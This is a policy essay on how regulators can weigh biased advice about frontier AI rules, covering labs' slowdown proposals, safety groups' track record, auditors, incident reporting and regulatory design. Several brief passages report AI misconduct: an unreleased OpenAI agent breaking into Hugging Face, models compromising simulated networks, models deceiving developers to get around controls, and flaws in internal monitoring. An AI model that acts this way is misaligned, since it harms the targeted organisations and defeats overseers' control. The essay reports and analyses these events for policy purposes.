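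The advocates could also compare Anthropic's draft with a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill did not let evaluators certify themselves. It would override largely the same state laws, as Hashim acknowledges, so anyone who preferred it couldn't object to overriding those laws on principle. Hashim also thinks Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models escaping control. Someone ready to condemn any bill from Anthropic would have had no reason to mention these strengths.

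The complaint about the threshold is less consistent, because Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, which uses the same figures. Mowshowitz replies that the figures were always a compromise and that the Hugging Face incident strengthens the case for lower ones. SB 53 also uses the figures for a different purpose, to help define which risks companies must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can step in.

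This episode shows that advocates like Calvin don't support every bill that promises AI safety. But every objection in the table was a call for a tougher bill, so it leaves open whether they would ever oppose a rule for being too strict. A group that supported any tightening of the law and opposed any loosening would have taken the same positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and the leaked draft. To distinguish these advocates from such a group, a legislator would need to see them oppose a restriction that was harsh but useless.

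### The charge of false alarms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Some well-known warnings about AI gave a date or concerned a particular model, so readers can compare them with what happened next.

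In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the year and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm looks overdone for that model, but it had some basis, since Max Weiss used GPT-2 that year to write more than half of the comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan. OpenAI had also said from the start that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Because the warning came from a company, it is weak evidence about the judgment of safety groups.

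The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs carried on, and the next models caused no catastrophe. But the letter hadn't predicted one within six months, so it is hard to judge as a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He was running an AI company that a pause would have hurt, so he isn't neutral, but his reason is a good one.

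In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. This partly supports Amodei's forecast, although his own company did the assessment. If the safeguards work, there will be no attack to prove him right, just as an industry warning about a rule can't be tested if it stops the rule from taking effect.

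The warnings about hacking have held up best. When SB 1047's supporters warned of AI cyberattacks in 2024, Dean Ball could reasonably reply that nobody had shown models to be dangerous enough to justify the bill. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since tested models on simulated computer networks. No model took over one of these until April 2026, and that network was small and weakly defended. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

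The results show that capability rose very quickly, and the institute neither sells AI models nor campaigns against them. But the results don't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same to a well-guarded company, because the models ran with their safeguards off against an undefended network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

There are too few of these warnings to estimate how often safety groups are wrong, and famous warnings aren't a representative sample. Even a high error rate wouldn't prove that regulators should ignore the groups' warnings. If missing a real disaster is 20 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, a warning is worth acting on whenever its chance of being right exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most of the warnings worth acting on could therefore turn out to be false. A group can be justified in warning often, but not in giving the same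 warning about every model, because such warnings have a likelihood ratio of one and don't help regulators tell dangerous models from safe ones.

Regulators can't check whether a warning was right if it gives no date. Amodei took more of a risk of being proved wrong in September 2026, when he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. By September 2027, regulators should have a better idea of whether he was right.

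### Funding and ties to the labs

Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that technologists worried about AI have spent vast sums on safety research and organisations. Many of these organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders focused on existential risk. These ties could bias their advice, leading a group to exaggerate the danger if its donors fear extinction, or to go easy on a lab it depends on for access.

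Much of the criticism concerns METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and which Amodei named as a possible evaluator to work inside Anthropic. Olson reports that industry sceptics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf adds that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

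METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. It has also found faults that the companies can't have welcomed, such as the vulnerabilities one of its staff found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. And an evaluator with no connection to any lab might not know where to look for problems. But if Anthropic has the authority to dismiss its evaluators, they still have a reason to be lenient with it, however they are funded.

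Ties to Anthropic clearly didn't keep the wider safety movement quiet about the leaked bill. But Encode is a campaign group and needs less from the labs than METR does, so its independence is only weak evidence that METR is independent. Evaluators also have a commercial interest that they should declare in that debate, because a licensing rule could bring them work and keep out cheaper rivals.

### Four labs ask to slow down

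On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival labs endorsed slower AI development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs xAI under the name SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

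Some reports described this as support for a possible pause, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

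Four labs asked on the same day for a slowdown of their main product, which companies rarely do. Calvert's argument about biased advisers implies that this should have been very persuasive, but many officials and investors weren't persuaded. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, although later that month he signed the White House Accord, which advocated steps similar to Amodei's first one.

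### Why many people didn't believe them

According to Olson, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Anthropic had the most to gain from this because, as Karpf points out, it was winning. Amodei gave the suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is true, his proposal would have done little harm to Anthropic's interests.

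Wanting to preserve a lead explains Musk's support less well, since SpaceXAI trailed the other three. He may have hoped to catch up while they slowed down. His three-word statement also didn't commit him to anything. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, then announced his own AI company less than four months later.

Investors also expected Anthropic to file within days for a share offering that would raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion. Farrell and Gibbons's "mutual discipline" may not restrain a lab here, because the claim that its models are powerful enough to endanger the world could both alarm legislators and excite investors. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

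The labs may also have feared harsher restrictions. Midterm elections were 51 days away, some legislators were begging to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced models illegal. A lab that thought a ban was likely had little to lose by endorsing milder limits. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

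Another charge is regulatory capture, meaning that the industry was trying to write its own rules. Karpf argues that Anthropic wanted the government to require every company to do the testing that Anthropic already did. If so, that is a good reason to give less weight to Anthropic's endorsement, but it doesn't show that the testing is a bad idea.

The people who doubted the labs had interests too. Gurley and Sacks are venture capitalists. Jensen Huang, who promotes open-weight models, runs Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Sacks has repeatedly called the push for AI regulation an attempt at regulatory capture. If he would say this about any rule that a lab supported, the charge gives regulators no information about a particular rule.

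### Evidence that they meant it

Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and the company later said it had paused training of its most advanced models. Both steps look expensive, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to postpone its offering, since it was losing ground to Anthropic and the stock market was unsettled. A pause in training is also hard for outsiders to confirm. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

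Many of the labs' employees had asked for a slowdown before their bosses did. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed a statement by staff of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought using their names might hurt their careers. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and called for a pause. Because he gave up his job, his call is hard to explain as a bid for market share.

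Dean Ball also signed the staff statement. He had said in 2024 that evidence of danger would change his mind, so his signature counts in the warning's favour. But in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the current one, so the labs would not be giving up very much.

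A regulator can also check whether a company took its position before it had the suspected motive. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and it had endorsed SB 53 a year before investors were awaiting its share offering. The offering therefore doesn't explain its general support for rules. Its call for a slowdown is more recent. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported in June 2026 that the company wanted labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, and he took it up when Anthropic was ahead. Either more dangerous models or Anthropic's commercial lead would explain this timing.

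Amodei's essay admits that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. This may be the most believable part of the essay, because it reflects badly on his own company and a regulator can ask to see the records.

### Ruling out a hidden benefit

On the night of the endorsements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) agree that the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but note that they were competing with each other and with China.

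Competition makes the dare a poor test, because Sacks could not have told a sincere lab from a scheming one by watching whether it slowed down alone. Suppose a lab values the outcome at 10 if every lab races, 12 if they all slow down and 4 if it slows down alone. It will ask everybody to slow down but refuse to go first, whether the extra 2 comes from a safer world or from locking in the lab's lead.

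A regulator has a similar problem interpreting labs' endorsements of a slowdown. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify one. A lab that could only lose money from a slowdown might endorse it 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, so its endorsement should raise her estimate to 89%. A lab that would also benefit from preserving its lead might endorse a slowdown 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so its endorsement should raise her estimate to only 57%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either kind of lab, her estimate should rise to 70%. She should treat an endorsement as a statement against interest only to the extent that she can rule out a hidden benefit to the lab.

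She can try removing the benefit from the proposal to see whether the lab still supports it. If she suspects a lab wants to freeze its lead, she could propose a limit that binds only the leading company. If she suspects it wants evaluators it can control, she could propose having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

Anthropic's leaked bill looks weak on the second point. Mowshowitz complains that the company was still offering the draft as a template in September, the same month Amodei publicly asked for evaluators with deep access to every lab. The draft would let labs pay their evaluators, and nobody would license the evaluators. Cimino says the draft translated older proposals into legal language, and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. That is plausible. In November, Amodei outlined principles for a stronger law, with embedded evaluators and speed limits to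 prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Legislators could learn more by writing those principles into a bill themselves, with evaluators that Anthropic doesn't choose, and seeing whether the company still supports it.

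## Legal and procedural ways to get better information

Redrafting a bill can show whether a company's position depends on the text, but it takes months, and legislators can't do it for every claim. Laws can also punish false statements, make companies hand over facts, or let officials collect their own evidence. Agencies can change what they ask commenters to provide. Few of these methods have much of a track record in AI, so most of the evidence about them comes from theory and other industries.

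### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how the developers manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also penalises false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

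These duties cover lies about safety but not most objections to rules. If a company said that a testing rule would cost it $50 million when it expected to pay $10 million, the duties wouldn't apply, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk. Lying to an agency about something material is a federal crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company didn't believe its own forecast.

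The fines are also small for companies of this size. If a false safety claim let a company release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the company were certain to be fined.

Harsher penalties could silence honest people. Suppose a safety group thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials would want to hear this, since even a much smaller chance might justify precautions. But if the law fined people $1 million for any warning that turned out to be wrong, the group's expected fine for speaking would be $700,000, and it would probably keep quiet.

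SB 53 reduces this danger by exempting a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". But the exemption also allows evasion, because a company's lawyers can replace "our tests found no dangerous capability" with "we believe the risk is low", which is very hard to disprove. Penalties are more useful when a regulator asks a question with a definite answer, such as how many tests the company ran and how many the model failed.

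### Why companies might stop looking for harms

Nobody can punish a company for hiding a risk it never discovered. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, by investigating the product herself, fining the company if there is proof of harm, or trying to ban the product without proof.

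Suppose the product would earn the company $50 million. If nobody has investigated the product and the regulator expects little harm, she allows it, and the company keeps the full $50 million. If the company investigates and reveals a harm, she fines it $20 million, so the company prefers not to investigate.

If the regulator expects serious harm, she bans a product that nobody has investigated. The company could avoid the ban by proving that the harm is tolerable, but in this case the fine that gives the regulator the right incentives takes all the company's profit, so it again gains nothing by investigating. Capping the fine at $30 million would give the company a reason to investigate, because it would keep $20 million.

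Figueroa and colleagues find this conflict throughout their model. When fines and bans lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, companies have no incentive to investigate harms themselves. To give them one, legislators have to accept some worse decisions later, for instance by limiting fines for serious harms or allowing bans without proof for minor ones.

The model mainly concerns products that a company can't easily modify, like asbestos. AI companies can often retrain a system or add safeguards, so they have more reason to look for problems. Still, a law that requires companies to disclose what they find should probably also require them to test.

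### Risk summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators struggle to see what happens inside a company, and required reports address this. The California and New York laws take similar approaches, and the table compares their main terms as Kwon and Casper described them in January 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly |
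| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Certain employees | None |
| Independent check of what companies report | None | None |

Neither law specifies which changes to an internal model require an updated disclosure between reports, so a company could change a model substantially in January and not disclose it until the next quarterly summary. New York can use its register to see which developers to watch, but not which systems they run internally.

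A short deadline gets officials a warning sooner, but the company may know less when it writes the report. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been breached, OpenAI announced that its own agent was responsible. A law could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account within 15 days.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. As signed in 2025, SB 53 counted a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury. A separate category covered models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excluded deception in tests designed to provoke it. Many of the episodes the labs were examining in 2026 could fall outside both categories.

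Incident counts can also make careful labs look bad. Suppose two labs each have 100 incidents. One monitors its models closely and catches 80, while the other catches 10. If both report honestly, the careful lab appears eight times as dangerous. A regulator who punished labs for high counts would encourage them to monitor less. US aviation handles a similar problem by often waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

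Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports and make it riskier for the company to exaggerate. If 40 engineers know that a trial version of a reporting system cost $2 million, one of them might contradict the company's public estimate of $50 million.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work might have to rely on older, more general laws. The anonymous signatures on the 2026 staff statement suggest that some lab employees still fear for their careers. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so officials need access to the underlying records to check their claims.

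Giving officials those records could expose trade secrets. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents and exempts the reports sent to the state from public records requests. This protects companies from rivals and hackers, but it also prevents outside experts from spotting false claims. Neither law includes an independent check, so officials mostly have to trust a confidential summary unless they investigate.

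### Testing by governments

Regulators who can test a model themselves rely less on other people's opinions about what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's newest models to learn how well they could break into a simulated company network, so it didn't have to trust claims from OpenAI or its critics. Governments have been arranging more of this testing. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the UK institute that is deliberately broader in scope.

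Testing a model before release can come too late if the company already uses it internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Government tests also provide little information about what a rule would cost, so officials would still need companies' advice on that.

Political support for federal oversight has been unsteady. President Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in 2025. When he announced a new AI policy in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). An institute that depends on voluntary access and a friendly administration may lose either when its results become inconvenient.

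### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds private auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The commitments are "morally binding", which here means voluntary, though legislation may follow.

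The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

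A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' boards are supposed to review the auditors' reports, but none of the five commitments requires a company to publish a report or show one to a regulator. If the reports stay private, they may improve the companies' decisions, but officials would learn nothing from them.

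Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but an official can check her claim by reading the Accord.

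If an auditor approves every company, regulators learn nothing from its approval. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to pick one that does this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and three colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

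The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging whether a company can control an AI model. But random assignment, central payment and rechecking would be possible under the Accord, and none would require officials to know in advance which auditors were honest.

### A choice of rules

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, Fryer starts from the problem that regulators often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies take advantage of this. A standard answer in the economics of regulation is to let companies choose between regulatory tracks. If the regulator designs the tracks well, a company's choice reveals information the regulator couldn't get by asking.

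Suppose a safe company's model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, and a risky company's has a 20% chance. Both companies would call their models safe if asked. Instead of asking, the regulator offers two tracks. On the fast track, a company can release its model immediately but must pay $100 million if there is a serious incident. On the tested track, it pays $10 million for outside testing and owes nothing more.

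| | Expected cost of the fast track | Cost of the tested track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe company | $2 million | $10 million | Fast |
| Risky company | $20 million | $10 million | Tested |

The regulator now knows which model needs more attention, and the safe company avoids $8 million of unnecessary cost. A company that opposes all AI rules may object to both tracks, but it still has to pick one, and the regulator can learn from that choice even if the company's letter is uninformative.

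The two companies choose different tracks only if the tested track costs between $2 million and $20 million. If testing also delayed a release long enough to lose $30 million in sales, the tested track would cost $40 million, and even the risky company would choose the fast one. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of the cost of delay, which companies have reason to exaggerate.

The threat of a large payment also doesn't work on a company that can't pay it. If the risky company had only $40 million, it would expect to lose $8 million on the fast track, so it would choose the fast track. Even the richest lab couldn't pay for a true catastrophe. And if customers learn that risky companies choose testing, a company may avoid testing to protect its image.

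This example also assumes that each company knows how risky its model is. A risky company that mistakenly believed its chance of an incident was 2% would choose the fast track.

### Testing in stages

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products will do. The regulator can't observe what these developers expect.

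Suppose a product would be worth $100 million. The regulator expects it to cause $150 million of harm, while the developer expects $40 million. Economists would normally suggest charging the developer for whatever harm occurs, but this developer would still release the product because it expects to pay only $40 million. A tax set in advance can correct the decision about full release, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that it may lead to too much experimentation beforehand.

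One proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first approves the product or requires a trial, and decides how many people will take part. She then uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the product. She doesn't have to ask what the developer believes, because she relies on her own expectations and on evidence they can both see.

The chance that a trial with m users produces useful information is

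(m / k)^α

where k is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α, which is at most 1, is lower when small trials are more informative. If k is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of producing information. A larger trial teaches the regulator more but exposes more people to harm.

Regulators already use similar methods. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in 2015 where firms could try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. Several countries have tested driverless cars in restricted areas. These examples show that staged testing is practical, but they don't show that it works as well as the model predicts.

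In the model, the regulator can fully reverse an early release. That may be realistic for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded its weights. A trial can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. And if the regulator's own expectations are wrong, she may order expensive trials of harmless products. She would then need to hear objections from someone she had reason to believe.

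### What agencies ask commenters

Agencies could get better comments by asking better questions, starting with who funds each commenter. Since charities often comment on the same rules as companies that have recently funded them, an agency could ask each organisation to name any affected company or major donor that gave it more than, say, 5% of its budget in the past year. US appeals courts already ask groups that file friend-of-the-court briefs whether anyone else helped pay for them. Asking only who paid for a comment would miss most of the grants in Bertrand and colleagues' study, because companies can give to a charity without paying for a particular comment.

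Disclosure has drawbacks. Donors to an unpopular group may fear retaliation, and an official may dismiss a good argument because of who paid for it. Exempting individuals and very small groups would reduce the paperwork, but would also give companies a reason to fund very small groups.

An agency can also ask an objector which clause is at fault, what records show the cost, and what wording would end the objection. Agencies do use commenters' wording. *DOCKET* linked comments on US rules to the provisions they discussed and found that agencies had directly adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments linked to changed provisions and 26% of those linked to provisions new to the final rule. A language model judged whether the wording matched, and people who checked 70 of its judgments confirmed 80% of them. The adoption rates cover only provisions that agencies changed or added, so a typical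 suggestion is less likely to be adopted.

A blanket opponent can answer these questions too, by proposing to replace "must" with "may" throughout, but this at least makes its position obvious. Small commenters are a bigger concern. The owner of a translation business may notice that a definition accidentally covers her software, but have no cost data and not know how to draft a legal clause. The questions should therefore be optional for people like her and compulsory, if at all, only for large organisations.

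Agencies could also ask companies to rank their objections. In *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007), Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed that an expert with a reason to exaggerate on every issue can often rank the issues truthfully. A company that wants all ten of a rule's requirements dropped can't move one up its list without moving another down. The ranking would help an agency find the requirements most burdensome to the company, though it wouldn't measure their value to the public.

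### Comparing forecasts with results

To work out how often a company objects to workable rules, a regulator needs to learn which rules were workable. Agencies could schedule reviews to find out. When an agency adopts a rule, it could record each organisation's forecast of the costs and benefits and set a date, perhaps three years later, to compare the forecasts with the results.

A regulator could learn a lot from a few reliable reviews of past rules. Suppose she thinks a company is equally likely to be a near-automatic opponent, which objects to 90% of workable rules, or a selective critic, which objects to 10%. If a review shows that a rule the company objected to was workable, the probability that the company is a near-automatic opponent rises to 90%. After a second such case, it rises to nearly 99%. The same method would work for a safety group that had called adequate rules useless.

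Reviews are harder in practice. Harrington and colleagues found few rules with usable cost figures from both before and after the rule took effect, so agencies would have to decide at the start what companies must record. Companies supply most of the figures on actual costs, and one that had forecast a disaster would have a reason to report high spending. Reviews also can't test warnings about rules that an agency dropped, so a company with enough influence to stop the rules it exaggerates about could avoid being proved wrong.

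Scoring forecasts may also make cautious people stop giving them. An agency could accept ranges, such as "between $5 million and $30 million, most likely $12 million", and judge organisations over many forecasts. Otherwise a small group could lose its credibility over one honest mistake.

### Software that groups comments

At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Software can reduce the harm done by mass campaigns and very long submissions by letting officials read each distinct claim once and see how many people made it.

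*DOCKET* covers 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies. The software first groups near-identical letters. A language model then extracts claims from a representative letter in each group, and other models match the claims to provisions of the rule and to the agency's replies. Working with claims helps with AI-written letters that make the same point in different words, which a search for copied text would miss.

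The software's accuracy varies widely by agency. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of the software's matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The main matching model scored 0.69 on pairs that weren't in its training data. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, including OSHA, and below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, though the researchers had very few correct matches at those six to test it on. A stronger language model then checks uncertain pairs, and people who reviewed samples from eleven steps of the full process found the labels 95% accurate.

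The researchers also tried the software on the 2017 net neutrality docket, where the regulator had cited some comments by number. It found 88% of about 1,200 known matches. At that rate, it would miss six of 50 letters that each contained a new fact. It might miss more, because the test used comments officials had already noticed, and an unusual letter that nobody cited could be harder to match. About 29% of the comments in the collection also never reached the analysis in usable form, some because the software couldn't read the files.

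Agencies should be more careful about using AI to predict what the public would say. When researchers asked language models to comment on proposed rules, only 18–30% of the feedback matched what people had written. For most models, the feedback agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions, and assigning the models roles didn't fix this. An official who relied on such a model might get her own side's view back.

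Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on every AI system they use in a decision, documenting its purpose, tests and later changes. Caputo also proposes that courts defer more to agencies that audit their systems properly. A commenter could use the file to check whether the software had missed her letter. The proposal would add paperwork to a process that already has too much, although an agency could reuse one audit across many rules. In the meantime, officials could make their own estimate of how much the software misses by reading a random sample of the comments it set aside.
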